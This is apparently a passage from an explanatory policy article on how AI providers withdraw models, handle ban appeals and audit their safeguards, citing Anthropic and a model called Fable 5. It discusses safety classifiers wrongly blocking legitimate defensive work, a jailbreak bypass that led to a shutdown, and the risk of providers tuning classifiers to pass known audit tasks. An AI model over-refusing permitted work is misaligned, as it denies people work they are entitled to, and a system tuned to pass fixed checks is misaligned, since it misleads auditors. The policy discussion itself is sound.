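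Advance notice is harder to give when a provider withdraws a model because it is dangerous, since announcing the shutdown a week ahead gives attackers a week to use it. The provider can still tell customers in advance which older model will take over in an emergency, and explain its reasons afterwards. It has little excuse for giving short notice of an ordinary retirement.

Anthropic reversed about 11% of the account bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. A similar appeal would not help a defender whose single request is blocked during an attack, because the answer would probably come too late. Vetting defenders beforehand is more useful, along with an emergency contact who can lift a block for a known organisation within minutes. Anthropic plans round-the-clock monitoring of the channels through which researchers report jailbreaks. A similar desk for people whom the safeguards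 have wrongly blocked would cost money, and impostors would try to use it.

A successful appeal also requires somebody willing to overrule the original decision. If the same company writes the rule, applies it and hears the appeal, a customer can get a classifier's mistake corrected but has little hope of changing an unreasonable rule. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or a standards body, rather than developers, to define the levels of access. They argue that developers would be faster but that nobody independent would check their decisions. They consider thresholds written into law authoritative but slow and coarse. An institute or standards body would need enough expertise to judge the models and enough independence from both the companies and the government.

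Outside audits so far seem to have concentrated on attackers. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and found both versions extremely strong. This finding does not show how often the safeguards stop legitimate work. An auditor could assemble a fixed set of ordinary defensive tasks, such as reading an attack log or checking a repair, and run it on every new version alongside a fixed set of attacks. If the model refused fewer of the ordinary tasks while the attacks still failed, the provider could show that its safeguards had improved. The auditor would have to keep some tasks secret, or the provider could tune its classifiers to pass them.

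Published rules would let customers know in advance when a provider will restrict or withdraw a model. The scale for scoring jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could help if it specifies what happens at each level of severity. For the worst cases, Anthropic proposes to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms how serious the jailbreak is. The draft doesn't commit the government to anything. In June the Commerce Department, not the provider, decided that a narrow bypass justified shutting down Fable 5, so even perfect company rules would not have kept it online. Anthropic wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all leading developers. A law would give customers more certainty than a private understanding between one company and the White House, although smaller developers might find it harder than Anthropic to meet the requirements.
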